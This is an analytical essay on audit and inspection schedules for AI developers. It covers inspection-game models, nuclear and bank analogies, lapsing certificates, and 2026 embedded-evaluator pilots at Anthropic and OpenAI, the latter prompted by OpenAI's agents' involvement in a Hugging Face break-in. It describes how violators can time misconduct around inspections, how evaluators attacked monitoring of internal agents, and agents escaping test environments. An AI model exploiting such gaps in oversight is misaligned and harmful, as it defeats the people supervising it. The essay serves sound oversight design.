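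An AI developer can quickly change much of the conduct that matters. An engineer can narrow an agent's permissions the day before a visit and widen them afterwards. Unlike a factory, though, a developer can easily record every such change. If the records are complete and the company cannot edit them, a yearly reviewer can examine all twelve months, much as Brazil's auditors examined old purchases. That would deter misconduct between visits. But problems could still go undetected until the next review, so reviews would need to be frequent enough to catch dangerous failures in time.

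The evidence on deterrence does not apply to unintentional failures, such as Northmoor's missing logs. Extra reviews can help with these only by finding them. Bank examiners do find some weaknesses that a bank had missed and tell its managers about them, but the banking studies cannot separate the effect of this advice from that of the fear of penalties.

The six-week effort of 1986 is encouraging for interim reviewers who don't know a company well. The visiting staff had no inside knowledge of the institutions they examined, yet the growth in risky investments stopped when they arrived. But they had advantages that a small team of AI reviewers would lack: there were 250 of them, they knew what a bad property loan looked like, and their findings led to many enforcement actions and more than 500 criminal referrals.

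## Should reviews come on fixed dates, by surprise, or after changes?

For the same number of visits, reviews on fixed dates find honest mistakes soonest. Surprise reviews work better against people who would hide problems before a visit, but only if those people cannot tell when reviewers have visited. Reviews after a change can catch a dangerous new model early, as long as the developer isn't the only one who decides what counts as a change.

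### Keeping up effort and learning the facts

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a company whose quality is either high or low. The public cannot see the quality, so the company's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that quality is high. Effort makes high quality more likely but costs the company k per unit. Quality also changes by chance, so it can fall even when the company makes an effort. A regulator can pay for an inspection that always reveals the true quality, and it then publishes the result.

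Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until an inspector sees it. If T is the time until the next inspection, the company keeps working as hard as it can only if, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r+λ)T)] ≥ q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ

E is the average over possible inspection dates, λ is how quickly quality changes, and r is how strongly the company prefers money now to money later. In words, the next inspection must always be soon enough to make the effort worthwhile.

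Suppose λ is 0.9 a year, r is 0.1 and k is 0.45, which makes q equal to 0.5. With fixed dates, the company is most tempted to relax on the day after a visit, when the next one is furthest away. To prevent that, the regulator must visit at least every ln(1/q)/(r+λ) ≈ 0.69 years, or about every eight months. If visits are random and equally likely on any day, the expected wait for the next one is always the same, and the regulator needs only (r+λ)q/(1−q) = 1 visit a year on average. A fixed schedule requires more visits because it puts more pressure on the company than necessary as each date approaches.

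A random inspection may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If the regulator mainly wants to know the facts, perhaps to warn customers about a bad company, it should wait until its knowledge is old enough to justify the cost of another inspection. That wait is the same length after each similar result, so a fixed schedule is best.

When both aims matter, Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy is either fixed dates or a particular mixture. In the mixture, the regulator leaves the company alone for a set period after each inspection. It then inspects at once with some probability, and otherwise inspects at random at a constant rate. In the example, a quiet period of four months would end with a 40 percent chance of an immediate visit. Otherwise, the visit would come at random, at a rate of one a year. The average gap between visits would be about 11 months.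 A regulator with many companies could run this with two lists, one of recently inspected companies and one of companies it might visit any day.

Several things shift the balance:

- If effort is very costly for the company, random visits are better.
- If inspections are cheap, fixed dates are usually better, because the regulator can afford to come often enough to learn a lot and keep the company working.
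- If quality changes extremely fast and inspections are correspondingly cheap, purely random visits are best.
- If the regulator can also impose fines, Varas and colleagues expect the balance to move towards fixed dates, because the company has other reasons to behave.

Faster change also requires more visits. If λ doubles to 1.8 in the example, the regulator needs about 1.7 random visits a year instead of one.

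Other models reach different answers because the company has a different task in each. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball, 2023) models a worker on a long project who is fired if an inspection reveals shirking. Fixed inspections are best if hard work mainly brings success sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a disaster. Most safety work at an AI developer is meant to prevent disasters, which favours random visits. But *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds that fixed cycles, suspended while the company is reporting a lapse, are best when the regulator also wants the company to report its own lapses. AI laws rely heavily on companies' own reports, which is an argument for predictable reviews.

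None of these models fits an AI developer closely. In the model by Varas and colleagues, inspections never miss anything and a company has a single overall quality, whereas an AI developer has hundreds of safeguards. The distinction between effort and information is still useful. Northmoor's missing logs were an information problem, which regular checks solve better than surprise visits.

### When someone is waiting for the inspector to leave

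Other researchers assume that someone definitely intends to break the rules and wants to avoid detection for as long as possible. *Imperfect Inspection Games* traces this work back to Derman, who asked when to check a machine that might fail at an unknown time. In 1982 Diamond adapted the problem to a person who chooses when to start cheating.

In the simplest case, an inspector makes a full inspection at the end of each year and one unannounced visit during the year, and both reveal any violation under way. The violator picks a start date s and the inspector picks a visit date t, measured as fractions of the year, without knowing each other's choice. The violation lasts t − s if it starts before the visit and 1 − s if it starts afterwards.

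If the inspector always came at the end of June, the violator could start in January or on the day after the visit and get six months either way. The inspector can do better by choosing the date at random, in such a way that no start date is better for the violator than another. Suppose the violator thinks about starting later by a small amount d. That shortens the violation by d. But if p(s) is the probability density of a visit at time s, there is a chance of p(s) × d that the visit falls in the gap. The violator would then have avoided it and gained the rest of the year, 1 − s. The loss and the gain are equal when

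d = (1 − s) × p(s) × d, so p(s) = 1/(1 − s)

Adding up these chances from the start of the year gives −ln(1 − t), which reaches 1 at t = 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63. The inspector should therefore come on a random date between New Year and the middle of August, with later dates somewhat more likely. After that, the full inspection is so close that a visit would achieve little. The violation lasts 1/e of a year on average, or about 4.4 months.

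*On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) shows that the inspector doesn't need a completely free choice of date. Choosing secretly among three dates gives 5.5 months, and choosing among twelve gives 4.7.

All this assumes that the violator cannot see the visit. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) studied violators who decide what to do as the year goes on. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) found that with one interim visit, such a violator can cancel the advantage of surprise. A violation that starts in January lasts until the visit, and one that starts just after the visit lasts until the end of the year. Those two periods add up to 12 months, so one of them must average at least six months, however the inspector chooses the date. Avenhaus and Krieger recommend a schedule that the inspectors could just as well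 announce.

The table compares the average time to detection for a violator and for an accidental failure that begins at a random time.

| Interim visit | Violator who cannot see the visit | Violator who can wait until it is over | Accidental failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Announced for the end of June | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Secret, on a random date chosen as above | 4.4 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

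Surprise visits are slightly worse than evenly spaced ones for catching accidents, because they can leave long gaps. They are clearly worse against a violator who can watch the inspectors, because the visit tends to come early and leaves most of the year free for a violation. A second interim visit cuts the average time to detection to about 2.6 months if the violator cannot see the visits and to four months if the violator can.

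At an AI developer, everyone would notice a review team that arrives and asks for accounts. Once the team had left, staff could safely widen an agent's permissions unless the team might return the following week. Remote checks are more promising. If reviewers can read a copy of the logs without the company knowing which days they looked at, they get the full benefit of surprise. They can also check often, since each check takes little effort.

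### How quickly could harm follow?

Nuclear inspectors set the interval between inspections more directly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. It estimates a "conversion time", the time a country would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors should aim to detect a diversion in roughly that time.

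Avenhaus and Krieger give periods ranging from 7–10 days for highly enriched uranium or plutonium to three months for spent reactor fuel. At the German spent-fuel stores they describe, inspectors take a full inventory once a year and make a short routine visit every three months. On routine visits, they mainly check a random sample of the seals on the fuel casks, which takes about five minutes per seal.

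According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA pessimistically assumes in its estimates that the country already has all the facilities it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the bomb's other parts. The agency may accept a longer detection time for a country where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

If a country needs three months to build a bomb and inspectors find out after three months, other governments have no time to react. The interval between inspections should therefore be shorter than the conversion time by however long a response takes, and shorter still if inspectors sometimes miss things, so that they have a second chance.

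For an AI developer, the corresponding time would run from the failure of a safeguard to harm that nobody can undo. It would differ greatly between dangers:

- An agent that escapes from a test environment could break into another company's systems within hours, so no schedule of visits would be fast enough. The developer needs barriers that work and software that raises an alarm at once.
- If a filter against biological weapons fails, a would-be attacker still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. This probably takes weeks or months, but the developer cannot take back the information once the attacker has it.
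- If a developer uses a badly flawed model to build its successor, the flaw could spread to the next model. The time available depends on how soon that work begins.

Developers can deliberately lengthen the last of these times. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement. Outside reviewers could do a narrow check in two weeks, since METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. A review that covers several safeguards would need closer to 60 to 90 days. A waiting period protects the public only if the developer is willing to extend it when reviewers find something wrong.

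Physics and chemistry largely determine how long it takes to make a bomb from spent fuel. The corresponding times for AI are likely to shrink as models improve, so regulators would have to revise any interval based on them. Anthropic has already had to shorten a different deadline, the time it gives maintainers to fix a security flaw it finds in their software before it makes the flaw public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that the limit for serious flaws will fall from 90 days to 30 for reports sent from January 2027. The company had assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but AI has made both assumptions false.

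A regulator that sets a six-month interval for AI reviews should publish the assumption behind it, for example that an undetected failure would take at least nine months to cause a catastrophe. Critics could then challenge the estimate, and everyone would know when the interval had become too long.

### Giving each claim its own clock

Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year for the slow-changing parts of a company, such as its security arrangements and its rules for approving releases. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and automated monitoring would continuously track the fastest-changing parts, including a model's settings and its behaviour when customers use it. They add that auditors should also check more often where mistakes would do more harm or where the evidence is uncertain.

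The table applies this to five claims that Northmoor might make.

| Northmoor's claim | What could make it false | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can release a model without approval from the head of safety | Commercial pressure, bad habits or a new manager | Once a year on a fixed date; sooner if the rule or the manager changes |
| We log everything our internal agents do | One wrong setting, at any moment | Every hour, by software; outside reviewers also read a sample |
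| Our agents have only the access they need | An engineer in a hurry | About once a month, remotely and without warning |
| Our filter blocks requests about biological weapons everywhere | A new tool, a new group of users or an update | Every day, with test requests; also before anyone gets a new way to reach the model |
| Our best model cannot help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen | A stronger model, or better ways of using the same one | Before each new model goes into use, inside or outside the company; at least every six months after that |

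An hourly check would have revealed that logs were missing on the day the engineer turned off logging. Surprise visits are useful for checking the agents' access, because an engineer could temporarily reduce it for an announced visit.

The pathogen claim needs to be reviewed both after changes and on a fixed schedule. A new model is an obvious reason to test again, but an old model can also become more dangerous when somebody gives it a search tool or discovers a better way to prompt it. A rule that required new tests only for new models would miss these increases in risk.

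Daily and hourly checks can only settle simple questions. Software can confirm that log records are arriving, but it cannot easily determine whether anyone acts on the warnings in them. The yearly assessment should therefore cover the automated checks too, for example by turning off a test log to see whether anyone responds.

### Certificates that can lapse

Checks like these could update a live certificate, which loses its full status when one of its conditions fails. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a simpler alternative, a certificate that expires after a limited time unless the auditor renews it.

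Suppose Northmoor has a live certificate and its logging stops in May. The claim about logs fails immediately. The auditor should also review the claim about agents' access, having relied on the logs to check it. The claim about approving releases can stand because it does not depend on the logs. The certificate needs to record which evidence supports which claim. Otherwise the auditor must either suspend everything after a small fault or keep a conclusion that the evidence no longer supports.

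Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against reacting to every change. Suppose Northmoor makes 200 technical changes a month, two of which weaken a safeguard. If monitoring software catches both but also flags 5 percent of the harmless changes, the auditor gets a manageable 12 or so alerts, about ten of them false. With 10,000 changes and the same two real problems, the auditor would get about 500 false alerts, and a tired reviewer might dismiss the two real ones.

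A model's behaviour can also drift slowly without any single change that looks important. Software should therefore compare the model with the version the auditors examined, not just with yesterday's version.

A lapse must also have consequences, because Northmoor has little reason to fix the problem quickly if customers and regulators ignore a downgraded certificate. But if a lapse immediately halts all sales, Northmoor has a strong reason to keep the monitoring software from detecting it. A sensible middle course would be to halt only the activity that the failed claim covers. Northmoor would then have to stop running its internal agents until the logs were back, but could continue to serve customers.

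### Who decides that a change matters?

Someone has to decide whether a change is "material", meaning important enough to require a new review. The developer usually knows about a change first, and it also bears the cost and delay of a review.

Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself judges whether a model requires a new public risk analysis. It must publish one when it releases a model that it determines to be "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it is using a model only internally, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A slow or optimistic judgment would delay the analysis without breaking the rule. A slow judgment could similarly delay the FRONTIER Act's out-of-cycle reports, which are due only after an assessor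 has reached a decision.

A numerical threshold seems more objective, but a developer can stay under it by taking smaller steps. Suppose Northmoor must have a review whenever a new model uses at least four times as much computing power as the previous one. It then trains two models in a row, each with three times the computing power of the one before. Neither requires a review, although the second uses nine times as much as the last reviewed model. Comparing each new model with the last reviewed model, instead of the previous model, fixes this problem.

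It is harder to prevent a developer from splitting a change into smaller ones of different kinds. Northmoor might train a slightly better model in March, give it a search tool in April, and let it run unsupervised for a whole weekend in May. Each step might look minor to the team responsible for it, and probably also to a reviewer who sees only one step at a time.

Researchers on nuclear inspections have studied a similar problem, in which someone steals enough material for a bomb through several small thefts. *Recursive inspection games* reports that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, so inspectors can plan their visits without knowing that number. This is encouraging for AI reviewers, who may not know how many small changes they have missed, although a developer's changes, unlike thefts, are usually legitimate.

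A developer could also delay a trigger. It might call a model an experiment while hundreds of employees use it, or postpone the meeting at which managers would have to declare it significantly more capable. Every trigger should therefore be paired with a maximum interval between reviews. If Northmoor must have a review after any material change and at least every six months, denying that a change was material can delay the review by at most six months.

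Brundage and colleagues find no agreed threshold, probably because no single number captures the danger. Accountants can compare an error with a company's profits. Computing power is easy to count, but a developer can make a model much more useful without using more of it, through better training methods or tools. Test scores reflect the danger more directly, but they depend on how hard the testers try. Neither measure would change if Northmoor gave the same model access to its payroll system.

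Until better measures exist, regulators could list events that always trigger a review, such as the first internal use of a new model, a new group of users, wider permissions for agents or any gap in the logs. The developer could classify all other changes itself but keep a complete record for the auditor to sample. Suppose Northmoor calls 300 changes minor and is wrong about five of them. An auditor who examines 60 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the five. The auditor could still miss all five, but sampling would make systematic abuse risky.

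### Intervals that companies set for themselves

Developers' frameworks currently say little about when outsiders should return. Charnock and colleagues quote passages from three of them, none of which sets a date. Anthropic promises evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same words, and OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes its models and safeguards on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, readers could by then be relying on information that is seven months old. Between reports, Anthropic can depart from the safeguards it has described, as long as it keeps track of noteworthy changes and generally explains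 them in the next report. It also says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

Outside review is less regular. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Anthropic must get a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. Anthropic's leaders decide whether the omissions are that serious, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can also make that judgment or request a review in other cases.

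Anthropic's earlier policy set a stricter schedule. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the original 2023 version required an evaluation of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It required another every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Combining fixed dates with reviews triggered by changes is a sound design.

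In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. Its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that staff used the extra days to improve the evaluations and that the delay posed minimal risk. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better compliance tracking. The new policy replaced the three-month interval between evaluations with an interval of six months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training.

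Three days probably made no difference, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. The longer interval matters more. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had made teams focus on frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the new policy is weaker, and that Anthropic should have committed to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months instead of promising to test models "routinely".

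Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the extra time has to produce much better tests to avoid slower detection. By the detection-delay formula, if evaluations every three months each find 40 percent of problems, a problem goes undetected for six months on average. Evaluations every six months would have to find 67 percent to match that. The average delay would be 4.5 months if they found 80 percent and nine months if they found 50 percent. Outsiders could judge the change only if Anthropic planted known problems in its evaluations under both schedules and published how many its staff found.

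## Could evaluators inside the company replace the audit cycle?

Between scheduled visits, outsiders see very little of a developer. Evaluators permanently embedded in the company would almost eliminate these gaps. Three short pilots in 2026 suggest that embedded evaluators can find faults that are hard to see from outside, so they could probably replace most interim reviews. They are a weaker substitute for the full external assessment, because the teams so far have mostly examined only part of a company and need the company's consent to stay.

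### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to use the company's internal systems directly, question its staff and read its records. Suppose Northmoor's records list every internal agent as monitored, but an engineer mentions over lunch a new tool that the monitoring software may not cover. An evaluator can run a harmless test through the tool that afternoon and see whether an alert appears. A visitor who read only the records would not have known about the tool.

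The evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. At a minimum, they would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what restricts those agents, and whether its models are aligned. This minimum leaves out much of a full assessment, such as protection against model weight theft, though Charnock and colleagues hope embedded assessments will expand to cover the rest.

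An assessment can have a fixed length, which helps both sides plan but may leave important questions open. It can also run until the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as completing a set of tests, perhaps with a maximum length. In both cases, outside scrutiny ends when the evaluators leave. Continuous evaluators stay, so they can follow a repair until it is finished and retest it after the system changes.

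If evaluators do leave, someone has to decide when they return. Visits can be periodic, event-based or unannounced. For an unannounced visit, the evaluator picks the day within an agreed period, but the company has to keep laptops, security checks and supervisors ready. In an ad hoc arrangement, neither side promises another visit. That suits a first trial, but it lets a company invite evaluators mainly when it expects a good result.

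Charnock and colleagues want continuous evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Each report would cover the evidence, the limits on access and any recommendations the company had not yet carried out. The company could redact narrow categories of sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing. It would also publish a plan for responding. The evaluators could take a serious unresolved problem to the senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

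### The 2026 pilots

METR ran the first pilot at Anthropic in March. A second followed at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In both, the evaluators attacked the systems that monitor internal agents to find out what those systems would miss. The third was the investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of the investigators' report, says they focused mostly on the week of July 7 to 13.

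| Pilot | Time on site | Team | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monitoring | Three weeks | One person from METR | Some of the live monitoring and security systems | One-off visit; part of the systems only |
| OpenAI, monitoring | Three weeks | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts; company devices only; broad public summary |
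| OpenAI, incident | Six days over three visits | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | Records of the agents' behaviour; answers from staff | No way to query the model; no direct access to infrastructure data |

Both monitoring pilots uncovered weaknesses that the companies had not known about. METR judged that one weakness at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic repaired another within 24 hours of METR finding it. These findings are good evidence that access to live systems helps, though no ordinary audit team looked for the same faults in the same amount of time. The pilots were also concentrated attacks by specialists, and a permanent team may find fewer faults per week once it has found the easy ones.

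OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the pilot, while the evaluators assessed it as it stood on or before July 21. A team working continuously could have tested both the repairs and the expansion.

The incident investigation shows how hard it is to set the length of a visit in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators initially had only two days on site, and that OpenAI later invited them back twice. They still had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

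The public also learned different amounts from OpenAI's two pilots. After the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted. In the incident report, the investigators could tell readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

### The agreements since October

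In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

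Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under these lowest-tier terms. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

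OpenAI announced four agreements on November 16. The company says all four assessors can publish independently, though it can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the assessors' accounts of two of the agreements. The table compares the five arrangements.

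| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Team and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, risks and incidents | Six people, ongoing | No company veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months | Two reports; no redaction of a finding just because it is unfavourable |
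| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful results | One training run in the first phase | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | On-site team, six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Specialist researchers | Findings as the work goes on, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

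Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about publishing what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard often fails, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions, so a careful reader would learn that something was missing but not what it was.

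### How close is this to an employee's access?

METR's access at Anthropic is fairly close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI's agreements are much narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly.

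OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. But in September Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, a standard the pilot does not meet.

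The subjects that the assessments leave out matter more for the audit cycle than the missing messages. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this is the main job of a compliance audit. OpenAI could therefore host all four teams and still have no outside check on whether its staff follow its safety framework.

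### Growing close to the host

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may become reluctant to criticise them. In Krywko's article, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up judging people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

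Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners at large American banks, whose record supports some of this worry. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. In 2009 he reported that supervisors had often deferred to the banks and hesitated to challenge them, and some of the staff he interviewed spoke openly of capture by the banks. His account covered one regulator and drew on interviews, so it cannot show how much closeness to the banks contributed compared with other causes, such as cautious managers or a shortage of expertise.

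Moving evaluators out of the building might make them more willing to criticise the company, but they might also find fewer problems. The bank ratings that Beyhaghi and colleagues studied suggest that remote examiners learn less.

Other industries try to preserve inspectors' access while limiting how close they become to the companies they inspect. American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Nuclear regulators rotate their resident inspectors between plants. Charnock et al. suggest similar rules for AI, along with periodic review of the findings by the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the developer. Such review seems especially useful because, unlike rotation, it retains what the resident team has learned. A newcomer may need months to understand a developer's systems.

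METR's record so far is mildly reassuring. In May, two months after its pilot at Anthropic, it published a critical review of one of the company's risk reports. But the pilot placed one person there for three weeks, and six people who have shared an office with Anthropic's staff for two years will be a much harder test of METR's independence.

Money and future work can also bring evaluators too close to the company they assess. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers should know both facts, though neither shows that an assessment will be lenient. They should also know that the companies chose the evaluators in these cases.

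### What if the company changes its mind?

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to host these evaluators. Apollo's placement at OpenAI ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks unless OpenAI renews them, although thezvi quotes a shared intention that Transluce will return for about eight weeks in early 2027. Anthropic's commitment to METR is ongoing but voluntary, and no regulator would step in if Anthropic withdrew.

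The threat of losing access could influence evaluators even if no company ever withdraws it. Suppose evaluators embedded at Northmoor find serious gaps in its monitoring. If they publish a harsh report, they may lose their access, and with it their chance to get the gaps fixed. They might reasonably decide to soften the report, and an outsider would see only a long and apparently successful partnership.

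An agreement could reduce this pressure by requiring six months' notice of any withdrawal and letting evaluators publish a final report that the company cannot block. Outsiders would also notice if a promised quarterly report did not appear. Apollo Research insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which should make a gradual narrowing of access easier to see. A law that guaranteed access would be stronger than any of these measures. The FRONTIER Act's ongoing assessments could provide that guarantee if the Commerce Department interpreted "ongoing" to mean a permanent presence.

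Companies have a serious reason to hesitate to host embedded evaluators, because evaluators write down what they find and courts can demand those records. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court that ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on the bank's data breach. AI developers face a real legal danger too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI over incidents that the state says showed a loss of control. As long as hosting is voluntary, a company that refuses evaluators avoids creating such records, while a more open rival takes the risk. This is another argument for requiring every large developer to host evaluators.

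Employees can also stop cooperating. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's incident report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. All three see the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators.

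### Are there enough evaluators?

Each pilot needed one to three people. Placing a permanent team of six at each of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025 would take 72 people, and more if they rotated regularly. Many would have to be specialists whom the developers also want to hire and can usually pay more. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation organisations may have to take staff away from research and pre-release model testing.

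Money is probably a smaller obstacle. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, including pay, travel and computing, 72 evaluators would cost about $29 million a year. METR said in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That would pay for all 72 for nearly two and a half years, though METR has many other uses for the money.

AI agents could do some of the reading, and they are improving quickly, but the summer's investigators found them unreliable. An agent built on the host's own model might also not be independent of the host. For now, it seems better to put permanent teams at the few most advanced developers and send visiting teams to the rest. Shared contracts and methods would shorten the negotiations over terms, which now take evaluators months.

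### What a permanent team costs

Northmoor's three-year cycle consists of one full assessment and two interim reviews. At the low end of the estimates by Brundage and colleagues, the assessment would cost $1 million and each review $300,000, for a total of about $1.6 million. Six embedded evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $2.4 million for one year, 50% more than the whole three-year cycle.

The table adds the mean detection delay. As before, we assume that a full assessment has a 0.8 chance of finding a failure and an interim review has a 0.4 chance. We also assume a 0.4 chance for an embedded evaluator's check.

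| Arrangement | Cost over three years | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| One full assessment and two interim reviews | $1.6 million | 15.6 months |
| Full assessment every year | $3 million | 9 months |
| Two embedded evaluators, who check each control every three months | $2.4 million | 6 months |
| Six embedded evaluators, who check each control every month | $7.2 million | 2 months |

On these figures, two embedded evaluators cost less than a full assessment every year and find failures three months sooner on average. The cost advantage would disappear if each evaluator cost more than $500,000 a year, which is possible for people with these skills. The comparison also leaves out the time Northmoor's own staff spend helping, although a permanent team doesn't need new access set up for every visit.

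Northmoor has 200 controls, so in both embedded arrangements each evaluator would have to check one or two every working day. They could keep up that pace for simple checks, such as whether log records are arriving, but would have little time for harder ones, such as whether a monitor would detect an agent that was trying to hide something. Software could do the simple checks, giving the evaluators more time for the harder ones.

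Even a team of six would cost less than 1 percent of what a company just above the FRONTIER Act's "large" threshold spends on AI each year.

### What would a separate team still add?

These delays assume a fresh chance of detection at every check, but a team that has learned to see a system as its builders do may overlook the same fault indefinitely. Suppose the six evaluators find 80 percent of failures in two months on average and never find the other 20 percent. If a separate team carries out a full assessment every three years and does not share their blind spot, it finds those failures after 27 months on average, and the overall mean delay is

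0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 27 = 7 months

Without a separate team, one failure in five lasts until an employee notices it or something goes wrong. A yearly assessment by a separate team cuts the mean duration of a failure to 3.4 months (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9).

Nuclear regulators in the United States station at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and they also send specialist teams from elsewhere every few years to examine subjects such as fire protection. The visiting teams supplement the residents' knowledge of the plant with expertise in the subject and experience of how other plants handle it. A team that assessed several AI developers could also compare their practices, which would be hard for evaluators at a single company.

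The separate team can also check the embedded evaluators. It could repeat a sample of their tests, read the warnings they dismissed and ask employees privately whether they would take a problem to the evaluators. It should choose what to examine before reading the evaluators' conclusions, or it may adopt their view of what matters. After that, it should use their knowledge freely, because a newcomer could waste weeks learning how the company's systems fit together.

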